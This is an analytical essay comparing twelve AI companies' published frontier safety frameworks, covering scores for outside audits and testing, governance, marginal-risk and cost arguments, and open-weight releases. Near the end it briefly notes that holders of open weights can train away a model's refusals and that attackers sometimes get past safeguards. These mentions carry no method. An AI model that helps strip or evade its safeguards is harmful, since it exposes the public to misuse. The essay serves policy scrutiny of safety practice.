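Where the law doesn't cover a company, outsiders have to rely on its promises. The most detailed comparison of these promises is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. The paper scores all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria.

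### How the twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 25 percent for a partial treatment, 50 percent for a moderate one, and so on up to 100. It scores higher for saying the company "will" do something than for saying it "may".

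Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because the researchers held a young industry to standards that other industries took decades to develop. But a company that combined the best provisions on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54 percent, so most of the companies could do much better using provisions that already exist.

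The scores measure only what companies wrote. A company that promises an audit gets credit even if it later hires an auditor who knows little about AI, while a company with good internal checks gets no credit for them if its framework doesn't mention them. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this, but it is a reason to treat G42's result with some caution.

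Independent oversight was one of the weakest areas. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for these risks, and only OpenAI and Naver clearly gave a board committee the job of overseeing them. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside testers write up their findings without interference, a criterion that matters a great deal to those testers.

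### Outside scrutiny on its own

Thirteen of the 65 criteria relate most directly to outside scrutiny. Eight cover whether outsiders look for unknown dangers, validate the company's threat scenarios, verify its safeguards, and vet or repeat its tests. One covers external audits. The other four cover sharing test results, reporting risks publicly, exchanging information with governments and other companies, and not interfering with outsiders' findings.

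The table below gives simple averages, in percent, of the scores Stelling and colleagues awarded. They don't group the criteria this way, and their overall score weights the criteria by importance.

| Company | External audits | Outside tests and checks (8 criteria) | Publishing and sharing (4 criteria) | All 13 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75 | 28 | 64 | 42 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 50 | 23 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
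| Google DeepMind | 10 | 4 | 31 | 13 | 20 |
| Amazon | 50 | 9 | 38 | 21 | 18 |
| Microsoft | 10 | 4 | 40 | 15 | 18 |
| xAI | 10 | 8 | 31 | 15 | 16 |
| Cohere | 25 | 3 | 31 | 13 | 8 |
| Meta | 10 | 4 | 25 | 11 | 21 |
| NVIDIA | 0 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 16 |
| Magic | 10 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 11 |
| G42 | 90 | 18 | 41 | 31 | 24 |
| Naver | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Mean of the leading three | 45 | 18 | 45 | 28 | 29 |
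| Mean of the seven second-tier developers above G42 | 16 | 4 | 29 | 13 | 15 |

The three leading developers average 28.5 percent on outside scrutiny and the seven second-tier developers average 12.9 percent, a gap of 15.6 points. The gap in overall scores is a little smaller, at 13.6 points, and this remains true if the second tier includes G42 and Naver.

Almost all of it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind scores about the same as the second-tier average. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI score higher than Google DeepMind, and Cohere, which came last overall, scores the same as Google DeepMind. Apart from G42, none of the seven comes close to OpenAI.

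Small differences in the table mean little. Raising a company from 10 to 25 percent on a single criterion adds just over a point to its average, and two careful readers could easily differ by that much. The gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is too large to explain this way.

The second-tier developers score about two-thirds of the leaders' average on publishing and sharing, but only about a quarter on outside tests and checks. Publishing its own results is the easier promise for a company to make, because it still chooses the tests and writes the conclusions.

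The audit column also gives credit for more than audits of whether a company follows its framework. OpenAI got its 50 percent for outside checks of its security and stress tests of its safeguards, and Cohere got 25 percent partly for penetration testing, though neither had promised an audit of whether it followed its framework. G42 and Anthropic score highest because they had promised one.

### Why "present" says so little

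In its December 2025 comparison, METR recorded only whether each framework contained nine common elements.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
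| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans to update the framework | 12 | None |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all nine elements, but so do Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have the most gaps.

All twelve companies include accountability in their frameworks, but they mean very different things by it. NVIDIA describes internal teams that can intervene in product launches, along with interviews with its engineers. At Naver, a working group decides which risks to raise with the board. Magic has a staff member report to its board every quarter and says outside advisers might help with its tests. Cohere's chief scientist makes the final decision on whether a product is safe, although customers can run their own tests before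 they launch something built on Cohere's models.

These arrangements may be useful. A Cohere customer with a good security team could find a real problem, but would have no duty to tell anyone else about it. G42, by contrast, promised a yearly external audit of its compliance and a yearly external review of whether its framework was adequate. G42 and NVIDIA get the same mark in METR's table, but Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90 percent on external audits and NVIDIA zero.

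On its list of frameworks, METR warns readers not to take a document's inclusion as an endorsement of its substance.

### What changed after the scores

Both comparisons use version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and Meta's first framework. All three companies rewrote or revised these texts in 2026, so the scores are partly out of date.

Anthropic's current policy might score higher or lower than the one the study rated. The earlier policy earned 90 percent for sharing information, partly because it promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than the basic level of protection. The current policy doesn't include that promise, but it does provide for outside review of some Risk Reports, which the study's score couldn't reflect. Even with a zero for sharing information, Anthropic would average 35 percent across the thirteen criteria,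 more than any other company in the table.

Meta's score would probably rise, because its new framework lists in detail what the company will publish. Google DeepMind's would probably change less. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes tracking some risks earlier as an improvement but calls external accountability "still limited", because Google doesn't specify when it would bring in outsiders or what information they would get.

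Some promises had already weakened before 2026. In a February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it had replaced that commitment with a statement that it "may" give vetted outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues found no explanation for the change.

A newer rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), draws on evidence up to June 3, 2026. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. Meta's grade is only one step below Google DeepMind's. The institute also recommended that both companies set up audits.

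The institute's grades cover more than outside scrutiny, and they don't show that the leaders are improving. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A second-tier company could get closer to the leaders without improving.

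The index doesn't grade Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere or Magic. For these five, the scores from 2025 are still the most useful comparison.

### Whether a trailing model adds risk

A company whose models trail the frontier can argue that they add little danger, because anyone who wants to misuse AI can already use a better model. On this view, outside testers should spend their limited time on the leading companies.

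Magic and G42 built versions of this argument into their frameworks, as the passages collected by METR show. Magic promised to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models passed 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public coding test. G42 compares its model with another organisation's model that evaluations have definitively placed below a danger threshold. If G42's model scores lower on relevant open benchmarks, G42 presumes that it is below the threshold too.

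G42's version is better because it compares the new model with one that someone has tested and found to be below the threshold. A comparison with a model already on sale could just show that the two are equally dangerous. Magic's trigger has a different weakness, which is that a coding score is poor evidence of whether a model can help with biological weapons, one of the company's listed concerns.

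The argument also leaves out safeguards. A leader's model may be able to plan a cyberattack but refuse to do so for most users. If a follower's model has the same ability but weaker safeguards, attackers can get help from it that they couldn't get before.

This can be true even when the safeguards are equally good. Suppose five companies sell models with the same dangerous ability, and a determined attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards on each one. If the chances are independent, an attacker who tries all five has about a 23 percent chance of success. The same trick often works on several models, so the real increase would be smaller, but not zero.

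The argument weakens further over time, because followers catch up. People might have excused xAI as a follower in February 2025, when its draft framework proposed thresholds for cyberattacks. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released that July, exceeded those thresholds. The framework xAI published in August no longer contained them.

None of these ratings measures how many months each company is behind the frontier. A single figure could mislead, since a company can be close behind in hacking but far behind in biology. Stelling and colleagues counted xAI and Meta among the five frontier companies because of their models' capabilities, so those two have the weakest claim to an exemption.

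Suppose a follower is eight months behind. If a leader's model reaches a dangerous level in January, the follower has until September to prepare. If it waits until September to look for a tester, agree a contract and set up the tests, it will either delay its launch or release the model without those tests. A company can reasonably promise fewer outside tests while its models are weak, but it should arrange outside testing before it catches up.

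The leading companies also use the argument from competitors, which Google DeepMind added in version 3.0 of its framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic justified rewriting its policy in February 2026 mainly by pointing to a collective action problem: total risk depends on every frontier developer, and a company that slows down alone would fall behind.

Stelling and colleagues warn that a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for its competitors. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for the opposing concern that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors go ahead anyway. This second concern gives companies a reason to coordinate but little reason to keep outsiders away, because outsiders could check whether a competitor's model is as dangerous as the company claims.

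Meta has moved away from the comparison. In its first framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe scenario. In the current one, Meta asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, which it could do even if a competitor's model would contribute just as much.

Cohere promises less for a different reason. It leaves out nuclear risks and the risk that a model copies itself because it considers the research on them immature. That may justify not setting a precise threshold, but a second opinion is more valuable when the evidence is uncertain.

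### What outside review costs a small company

The argument from cost is stronger, but it applies to fewer companies. A $1 million review would cost 1 percent of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue, and 0.001 percent for one with $100 billion. Because this argument depends on a company's size rather than its distance from the frontier, it doesn't justify asking less of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta or NVIDIA.

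Cost doesn't seem to explain much of the difference in scores. Cohere is a fraction of Google's size, yet their frameworks score the same on outside scrutiny. Microsoft scores about half as much as OpenAI, and NVIDIA less than a third as much. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a small company might also make grand promises because nobody expects it to keep them, which could explain why companies outside the frontier five have the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

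Some promises also cost almost nothing to keep. Once a company has agreed to an outside test, letting the tester publish without interference adds little expense, but all twelve companies scored zero on this. Stating in each model's report whether anyone outside the company had tested it would also cost little. Cost is a better excuse for not having a yearly review or a team of embedded evaluators.

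Cohere or Magic may find it harder to get testers' time than to pay for it. METR doesn't charge for its risk assessments, but its staff is limited, so it would make sense for it to put a frontier developer first. Small companies could share a tester or agree to a narrower review of their models' most dangerous abilities. Either option would still give outsiders more than a promise to report to the board.

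### What open weights let outsiders see

A company that publishes its model's weights can argue that it needs to make fewer formal promises, since anyone can examine the model. Meta rightly counts such inspection among the benefits of open models. Researchers can run any test for as long as they like and publish the results without asking Meta. No contract that OpenAI has published gives its testers that much freedom.

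But these researchers can examine only the model, not the training records and internal decisions that an embedded evaluator could see. They also have no duty to do the work, so a popular model may attract hundreds of researchers without anyone running the expensive biology test that matters most.

The inspection also comes too late to stop the release. A company can withdraw a closed model or add a filter to it, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, for example by training away its refusals, whether to test the model or to misuse it.

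This also undermines the argument from marginal risk. An open model that is eight months behind may be weaker than anything the leaders sell, but the leaders' models come with filters, and the companies can ban users who misuse them. The open model could be the first at its level that an attacker can run privately without safeguards.

Meta can't rely on openness for its recent work, because it released Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Outsiders couldn't inspect the model's internals on their own, and Apollo Research needed Meta's cooperation to test it.

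To its credit, Meta promises preparedness reports for both open and closed releases, so it doesn't use openness as a reason to publish less. It could also release a model in closed form first, give outside testers a fixed period with a version that has no safeguards, and publish the weights only after answering their findings.
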